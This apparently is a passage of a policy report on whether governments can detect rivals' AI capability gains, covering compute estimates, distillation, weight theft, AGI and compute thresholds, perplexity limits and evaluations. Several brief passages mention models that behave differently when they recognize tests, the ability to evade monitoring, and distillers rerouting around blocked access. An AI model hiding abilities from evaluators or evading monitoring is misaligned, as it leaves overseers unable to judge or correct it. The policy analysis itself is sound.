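A short calculation shows how big such a project is now. If a run needs C floating-point operations and uses N chips that each do s useful operations per second, it lasts

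T = C / (N × s).

In mid-2026, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 100,000 chips each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of that size would take about 145 days. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and network power, the run would need 140 megawatts.

The assumed speed is somewhat optimistic. It is 40 percent of the rated speed of the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024, whereas Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training in its cost estimates. At those rates, the same chips would need between five and a half months and just over a year. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would use more chips, which would draw more power.

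GPT-6 Astra took about twice as much compute as Grok 4. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, which have about two and a half times the rated speed of the older H100. If they also ran at 40 percent of their rated speed, 100,000 of them would complete 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days and draw 180 megawatts, or roughly 1.8 kilowatts each. A researcher at Epoch AI had earlier told Transformer that a run of this size would take at least 200,000 chips. That many H100s would have drawn 280 megawatts for 145 days, so the Blackwells use about half the electricity for the same work.

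Even so, 180 megawatts is an industrial load, about a fifth of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center, and the group estimated in September 2026 that its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts. A 180-megawatt site needs large buildings, cooling equipment and a grid connection, all of which outsiders can often find in satellite images or public records.

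They would learn much less about the run itself. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. In 2025, about half of the company's compute went to research and development and the other half to serving about a billion users. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training of released models. A final run therefore uses machines that would be busy anyway, so its start and end need not change the electricity bill much. A developer can also spread the run over several sites.

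When a company discloses too little about a model, analysts sometimes have to estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores, as Epoch AI has done for several Chinese models. This only works once the developer has released the model. A government worried about a secret project would want to do the reverse and estimate capability from compute.

### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

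Post-training is any training after the main run. Its most important form is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, often in mathematics or programming, where a program can check the result. Training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The model gets better at reasoning through long problems, detecting its own mistakes and using other software. Developers also train models on selected examples and on human judgments of their answers.

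Post-training used to be cheap. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving finished models, including better prompts, better tools and further training. They estimated that matching the benchmark gains from most of these methods would have taken more than five times the training compute, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training run.

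That figure no longer describes the leading companies. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training, on a cluster of 200,000 chips. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its latest major model, OpenAI credited work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), but did not give the share of each. Transformer reports that pre-training grew more slowly for a while partly because researchers found cheaper ways to turn compute into performance than larger pre-training runs. At the other extreme from xAI, DeepSeek reported that the reinforcement learning for its R1 model used 512 chips for less than two weeks.

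Suppose a developer post-trains the first model in the example above with 1 percent of its training compute, or 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 chips would finish in about two weeks and draw 14 megawatts, about 1.5 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. For a model of GPT-6 Astra's size on 10,000 Blackwell chips, the same share of compute would take about 12 days and draw about 18 megawatts, or 2 percent of that capacity.

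Reinforcement learning usually uses the hardware less efficiently, because a model writes its attempts one word fragment at a time and the chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes that the chips run at 5 to 20 percent of their rated speed. At those rates, the 10,000 H100s would need between one and four months. At 10 percent, a developer could still finish in two weeks with 40,000 chips and 56 megawatts, about 6 percent of Colossus 2's power. An outside observer would have trouble noticing even a run of this size at a site that runs many jobs at once. The run would also be hard to distinguish from customer use, because a model does much the same calculation when it writes practice answers as when it answers customers.

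Proposals for monitoring AI often exclude projects of this size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale computing, which it defines as the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. This scope was chosen to avoid intruding on smaller projects. The two-week run above uses enough chips to qualify but doesn't last long enough.

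### Fine-tuning for one skill

A developer can improve a single skill by training an existing model further on a small, specialized set of examples. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues took a freely downloadable 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba and fine-tuned it on 1,000 difficult questions, each with a worked solution written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. It raised the model's score on a well-known American mathematics competition from 8 of 30 problems to 15.

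A test of 30 problems is a rough measure. The 1,000 examples cannot have taught the model much new mathematics. The researchers argued that the model had already learned most of what it needed in pre-training and that the examples taught it to reason at length. The cheap step therefore depended on expensive pre-training that another company had paid for, and anyone could download the resulting model.

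At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the training drew about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. Nobody outside could have known it was happening, let alone which skill the model was learning. Fine-tuning on computer intrusion or biology lab methods would look the same.

### More inference compute

Inference compute is the computation a system uses when it works on a task. A model can use more by reasoning for longer, making many attempts or dividing a problem among many copies of itself. After the fine-tuning just described, Muennighoff and colleagues stopped the model from finishing its reasoning early, and it solved 17 problems instead of 15 with the same weights.

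Repeated attempts help most when the system can check its own answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time looks useless if it gets one try, but with 100 independent tries it would succeed at least once about 87 percent of the time. The real gain is smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. But success is easy to check in many tasks that matter to governments, such as breaking into a computer.

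Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of this kind. GLM 5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used published software fixes to develop working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser that did not yet have those fixes. The attacks cost about $1,000 each. If all of the $1,000 went on renting chips at $2 an hour per chip, it would pay for one eight-chip server for less than three days.

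Inference can run on an industrial scale, and it took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. An Epoch AI study, summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that nearly two billion AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could soon exist, though this is an upper limit that assumes cheap models. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has for such work but cannot tell what the chips are doing. If OpenAI had moved a tenth of its inference capacity from customers to a secret internal project at the end of 2025, it would have redirected about 95 megawatts without changing its total power use.

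Counting operations per second can also be misleading. Bogaart and colleagues note that inference performance can improve much more than raw chip speed suggests. Performance also depends on the speed of a chip's memory and of its links to other chips, and Epoch AI has built a separate index to account for them.

### Better tools around the same model

A language model by itself only produces text. Software around it, which developers call a harness or scaffold, lets it run programs, search the web, operate a computer, keep notes and hand parts of a task to other copies of itself. A better harness can make an unchanged model faster or more reliable, and sometimes let it finish tasks it had failed before.

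Companies often change the model and the harness together, which makes it hard to measure how much each contributes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra alongside an update to the harness of Codex, its coding tool. Together, they completed tasks on a web browsing test 1.9 times as fast as the previous model and harness. OpenAI did not separate the two effects, and the figure measures speed rather than new skills. On a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for its predecessor.

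Building a harness takes programmers' time and some testing but no training. Other companies can build one too. The makers of Devin, an AI programming assistant, connected GPT-6 Astra to their own harness on the day the model was released. Outsiders have nothing to observe unless the developer releases the software or an insider talks. Judging a rival's model from a single test is also risky, because the same weights may perform better with tools that the testers do not have.

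### Better algorithms

Researchers also get more capability from the same compute, for example through better model design, cleaner data or more efficient training methods. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. More recently, Stewart summarized Epoch AI research which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Cheaper hardware and competition also lower prices, so prices are only a loose measure of algorithmic progress.

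If compute requirements halve every eight months, then after two years a developer needs an eighth of the original amount. A model that once took 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts for 145 days would take 12,500 chips and 17.5 megawatts for the same time. There is no known minimum for compute like the minimum amount of fissile material needed for a bomb, and the compute needed for any given capability has so far kept falling.

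An outsider may learn of a new algorithm when its inventors publish it, or notice that a company has started hiring specialists in some method. If the company keeps the algorithm secret, its power use and chip purchases need not change. The research takes compute, because many ideas need testing and some show their value only in large models, so a company with few chips is less likely to discover a new algorithm. But once discovered, the algorithm may fit in a short document.

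### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers, sometimes with its step-by-step reasoning, and trains a weaker model to imitate them. This is usually much cheaper than developing the same skills through reinforcement learning. Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and the dispute is about companies that use it to copy a competitor's models.

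In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an "industrial scale." He said the results "appear to match" American models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander," according to PC Gamer.

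That September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a more detailed case in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for instance, allegedly used large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

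The companies allegedly reached the models through ordinary accounts, cloud providers and a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations," which hid where the requests came from. If one route was blocked, their software automatically switched to another. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions that their companies had bought in bulk.

These methods left traces on the American companies' servers. The agencies advise the companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions with far too much usage for one person. They also want the companies to compare records, since each may see only part of a campaign. The companies can learn from these records what a competitor asked about, but not how good the resulting model is. A competitor leaves no such traces if it downloads the stronger model and runs it on private machines,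 as anyone can with GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model on Moonshot's list.

The training that follows is brief. A rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A thousand of the chips in the earlier example would finish in about four hours. Developers may repeat this many times, but the total is still tiny compared with a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

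Accounts differ on how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. The advisory calls it the "core" of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement." Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that an American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks that July.

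The public evidence that large-scale distillation took place is much better than the evidence about its effect. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found Chinese organizations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. The three agencies infer that distillation is central from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies made but not how much their models improved. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' output.

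Some dates in the advisory also conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 had already come out that January. DeepSeek did update its models later in the year, which may explain the discrepancy.

The fine-tuning experiment with 1,000 worked solutions suggests why both sides could be partly right. A small amount of borrowed data can noticeably improve a model, but only if the model is already good. The Chinese companies still needed the chips and skill to pre-train their own models, and they have also made advances in algorithms. Distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead, since a company has to wait for a stronger model and get access to it.

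A government that estimates a rival's progress from its chips is more likely to miss an advance if the rival uses distillation. Reuters notes that distillation could weaken American restrictions on chip sales to China. Cost is also a poor guide to progress. The three agencies argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the real cost of the distilled data.

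### Theft of weights

A thief who copies the weights of a finished model gets its capabilities without training anything. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. To avoid attention, the thief could send it at a hundredth of that speed and still finish in a day. Two servers with eight H100 chips each have enough memory to run the model, though serving many users would take far more. The thief can also fine-tune the copy or remove its safeguards.

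In testimony to a US congressional commission, Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn argued that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that the best models were starting to offer a practical advantage in computer attacks (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). Anthropic had also withheld its Mythos model from the public, so Chinese analysts could not try it, and Lohn said China would have to steal the model to learn its abilities. In this case, a government might steal a model partly to find out whether its rival had crossed a threshold.

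Lohn also lists algorithms and practical knowledge of how to train models as possible targets. He describes past Chinese intrusions into American companies and government agencies, the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the distillation of American models, but no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. Such a theft is therefore plausible but has no public precedent.

If a model's weights were stolen, the victim might notice an intrusion or an unusual data transfer. Other governments would probably learn of the theft only if the victim told them. The country that received the weights could gain months or years of progress without building a data center or buying more than a few servers.

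### Which routes can outsiders see?

| Route | Compute and time | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Large pre-training run | 100,000 or more chips for months; well over 100 megawatts | Buildings, chip purchases and power supply, but usually not when the run starts or ends |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | From hundreds of chips for days to a full cluster for months | Little, unless it approaches the scale of pre-training |
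| Fine-tuning for one skill | Minutes to days on a few servers | Almost nothing |
| More inference compute | From one server to about half of a large company's chips | Total computing capacity, but not the task |
| Better tools | No training; programmers' time | Nothing before release |
| Better algorithms | Many experiments on existing chips | Publications and perhaps hiring |
| Distillation | Millions of requests, then hours or days of training | Unusual traffic, visible mainly to the stronger model's owner |
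| Theft of weights | No training; a few servers to run the model | Perhaps an intrusion, visible mainly to the victim |

Large pre-training runs, reinforcement learning on a similar scale, and inference for very large numbers of users or agents all need data centers that take years to plan and build and are hard to hide. Fine-tuning, better tools, secret algorithms and theft leave almost nothing for another government to see. Distillation leaves evidence, but private companies hold most of it.

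The quiet routes depend partly on the industrial ones. Fine-tuning, better tools and extra inference compute all work best with a strong model, which someone first has to train. A government that knows which rivals can carry out a large training run therefore knows a good deal about who might reach the frontier, but less about who could work just behind it, since anyone can download a capable model. After a large run, a developer can also spend months improving the model on the same machines, with no further construction and little change in power use, and may reach a capability threshold at any point during that time.

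## Is there a definite moment at which an AI system crosses a threshold?

A country's first nuclear test usually marked a definite moment at which it crossed a threshold, although even experts disagreed about some weak or failed devices. In AI, the most discussed threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning a system that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person, but people have never agreed on how to recognize it. Governments and companies have also set thresholds that are easier to measure, such as the amount of compute used in training. A system crosses these at a definite moment, but that moment may have little to do with what the system can do.

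### Artificial general intelligence as a threshold

In spring 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model trained to search the web and use other software while it reasoned. Some well-known commentators called it AGI, while others saw a modest improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan opened a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with this disagreement. If AGI is such a momentous milestone, they asked, shouldn't it be obvious when someone has built it?

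Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI would lack two properties that made the atomic bomb a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program to build it. The bomb's builders could be certain whether they had succeeded, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Success also had an immediate impact, since the bomb helped to end the war quickly and then reordered international politics.

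Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody will observe the arrival of AGI because every definition of it is flawed. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by its impact, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Kapoor and Narayanan like the focus on impact but object that this definition describes the state of the world, which no laboratory test of a system can establish. For example, whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. Nobody could confirm that a system met the definition until businesses had used it for years.

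Other researchers define AGI by whether a system's internal processes let it understand causes, plan and learn new skills as people do. They have no reliable way to observe this, so they judge behavior instead, as Alan Turing did with his test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Developers then build systems that pass such tests without humanlike internal processes. A system could also transform the economy long before it resembled a person in every respect.

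Most definitions of the threshold rely on behavior in controlled settings, usually benchmark scores. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, defines human-machine parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Such a definition gives a date for the crossing, but developers can tune their systems to the exam, and a high score may not carry over to useful work. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed replacing the single threshold with six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman." According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, they did not specify which tasks to test, or how many a system must master to count as general.

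Kapoor and Narayanan point out that electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy, because companies first had to develop products, train staff and reorganize. They doubt that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead for long, since hundreds of thousands of specialists work in private companies that cannot keep secrets on that scale. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would not be "actionable." If they are right, AGI is not a threshold in the sense that matters to a rival government, because reaching it would not call for a response.

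The Turing test is a good precedent for AI thresholds. People had talked about it as a milestone for decades, and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes how strange it seemed that daily life continued after machines passed the popular version.

But the argument is weaker for thresholds narrower than AGI, and Kapoor and Narayanan say in a footnote that they leave military AI aside. One such threshold is the ability to find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing found thousands of such flaws in 2026. An intelligence agency could use this ability as soon as it had one copy of the model and a few servers, without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt. A narrow capability can therefore have an immediate impact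 even if outsiders can't observe its arrival.

### Self-improving research

Many people who expect a sharp break in AI progress expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that such a loop would begin within two to ten years. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that slow adoption by hospitals or factories would hardly affect the loop, because it would run inside AI companies, which are lightly regulated and already use their own latest models. It also argues that the resulting systems would be so capable that estimates based on today's limits would no longer apply.

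Even this would not produce a single moment. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted a gradual increase in automation, and the AI Futures Project agrees that its model has "no discontinuities", only growth that becomes very fast. It compares the process to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski.

The two sides disagree about how fast capabilities are growing, which affects how precisely anyone could date a crossing. Suppose testers can place a system on a capability scale only to within 5 points either way. If the leading systems gain 15 points a year, the testers can date a crossing to within four months either way. If progress speeds up to 45 points a year, they can date it to within about six weeks. Faster growth would make the crossing easier to date but leave a rival less time to respond.

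Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement and that it might have some sudden effects, so they want early warning systems for it. They add that no definition of AGI would provide this warning, because a company could have AGI without being close to recursive self-improvement, or be close to it without having AGI.

By the summer of 2026, some industry leaders were saying that the singularity, in which machines accelerate their own development, was beginning. "We are now, like, in the singularity," said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of "the foothills." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that OpenAI was briefing officials on Astra, a model that had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer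 science. Anthropic said that its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. But Axios notes that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

The psychologist Gary Marcus called the claim "laughable," according to Live Science. Marcus and the AI researcher Miles Brundage list ten tasks that an AGI should do as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and Marcus thinks the singularity lies beyond that. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, called the talk hype but conceded that AI was slowly taking over the work of improving AI. Much of this dispute is about what "singularity" means. Altman and Musk can point to real discoveries and to research that AI has already sped up, while Marcus is asking for a system that beats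 experts at everything. The two sides could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time." In spring 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said the company was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*). Such a percentage describes gradual progress toward a goal that each listener may define differently.

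The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that people will recognize the singularity only in hindsight. If capability grows exponentially, in proportion to eᵍᵗ, then the gain over the coming year is always (eᵍ − 1) times the present level. The curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point, so feeling close to a turning point is not evidence that one is near.

Changes in the pace of progress also take time to confirm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The analysis dates the change to April 2024 but includes a model released in November 2025, so it was completed at least 19 months after the change. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic seemed to have made half a year's normal progress in two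 months with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, either as a one-off jump or as the start of a faster trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was back on the old trend line. That is consistent with a one-off jump, but it could also happen if Anthropic kept its best model to itself and sold a weaker one.

### Compute thresholds in law

Arms control has historically relied on transparent tests, quantities or use. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, doubts that any of these would work for AGI. Legislators who needed an enforceable threshold have nevertheless chosen a quantity, the compute used in training.

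The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the resulting duties have applied since August 2025. In the United States, President Joe Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

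These laws use compute as a filter. In Europe, a developer can argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that later policies can use.

A developer can cross a compute threshold without gaining the capability that worries legislators, for instance by spending 10²⁶ FLOP on poor data or a failed design. A developer can also gain that capability without crossing the threshold, and this becomes more likely every year. If compute requirements keep halving every eight months, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take less than 10²⁶ in about 27 months. A training threshold also does not account for capability a model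 gains from extra inference compute.

Some leading models are already below the American threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was far less than outsiders had estimated. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes post-training, and another commenter adds that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. Read literally, California's definition of a frontier model covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 10²⁷ FLOP, but excludes most of the year's Claude models.

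A lower threshold would include more of them, but on November 30 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP because it would impose costs on smaller developers. Sacks put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later suggested that the gap was much narrower. If a frontier model can be trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, legislators have little room to set a threshold that covers every frontier model but exempts smaller companies.

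### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick closer to what a model has learned. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model reads a passage of N tokens, and just before each one it had given the correct token a probability pᵢ. Its log-perplexity, which researchers also call its loss, is

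L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower is better.

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.15. The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among about three equally likely options. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, for a log-perplexity of 0.63 and a perplexity of about 1.9.

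OpenAI's published log-perplexities start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for that model.

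Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). About a week later, Altman and Brockman also called for limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

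Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a better algorithm as well as when the developer buys more chips. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, agrees that perplexity can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply published on December 4, he stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures below are from Kaplan's essay, as given by Faisal. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

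| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can rank models but cannot measure how large a step in capability is. This objection does not affect Kaplan's example, which depends only on o3 ranking above GPT-4.5.

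Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. They could, at almost no cost, change the training method to make the loss look worse without making the model worse. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Kaplan would track loss alongside overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

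OpenAI's curve partly supports Kaplan. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexities despite being almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. But perplexity improved quickly again from GPT-5.3 onward, so it would have tracked the advances of 2026 better than those of 2024.

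Companies also cannot yet compare their log-perplexity figures. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.77. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that made discoveries in mathematics. Researchers could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared text.

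No such correction would show which abilities come with a given score. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." He adds that developers may not be testing for them yet.

### What developers know about their own models

The designers of the first plutonium bomb knew within seconds that it worked. When the blast wave reached the observers at the New Mexico test about 40 seconds after the flash, the physicist Enrico Fermi dropped scraps of paper and estimated a yield of 10 kilotons from how far they blew. Later measurements gave roughly twice that figure. Designers can still disagree about how well a device performed, as Indian scientists did after 1998, but the explosion itself is obvious.

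After training a model, an AI developer must find out by experiment what it can do. The leading companies have written capability thresholds to guide this testing. These thresholds are much more closely related to the danger than compute or perplexity is, but they can be hard to apply. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its highest threshold for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a sustained acceleration of research. The second condition requires a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months, so OpenAI could confirm it only after the acceleration had been under way for months.

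The results of any test also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems that they gave to a version of GPT-3 already on public release. Its score on one set of problems rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. The prompt did not change the model's weights, so the ability had been there since training. Better tools and longer reasoning have since brought out abilities in other models, often months after release.

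Outside evaluators have less time and access than a model's eventual users. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about that model's launch, says the British government's testers seemed to have had only shallow access. The post argues that it would be unsurprising if users with more time and newer techniques later found dangerous abilities the testers had missed.

An evaluation can therefore give stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. One success shows that the model has the ability, provided the evaluators rule out cheating and answers memorized from the training data. A failure may only mean that they asked in the wrong way or gave up too soon. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts to break into a certain computer. Evaluators who make 100 independent attempts have a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 500 has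 a 99 percent chance of at least one.

If a model fails n times in a row, evaluators can say with 95 percent confidence that its success rate is below about 3/n. That bound holds only for the prompts, tools and time limits they used. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and Pachocki expects newer models to recognize tests more often.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. The wait would give evaluators more time, but they could not expect to find every useful technique before it ended.

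Some companies have added safeguards without knowing whether a model had crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it included safeguards meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had crossed that threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

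## Can releases, benchmark scores or public feats serve as the missing signal?

A company that trains a new AI model usually learns what the model can do before anyone else. Foreign governments find out when the company releases the model, submits it for testing or announces an achievement. These disclosures can be more informative than a nuclear test, because anyone with access to a model can try it on thousands of tasks. But a company can usually delay or withhold a disclosure, whereas a government that tests a bomb cannot delay or withhold the shock wave.

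### DeepSeek-R1

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had previewed a similar model, o1, only four months earlier. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored level with o1 in competition mathematics (79.8 percent against 79.2) and somewhat behind it on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7). Anyone could download the weights, so outsiders could soon check the results.

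A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, nearly $600 billion, in a day. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Many people in Washington had assumed that restrictions on chip sales were keeping Chinese developers well behind.

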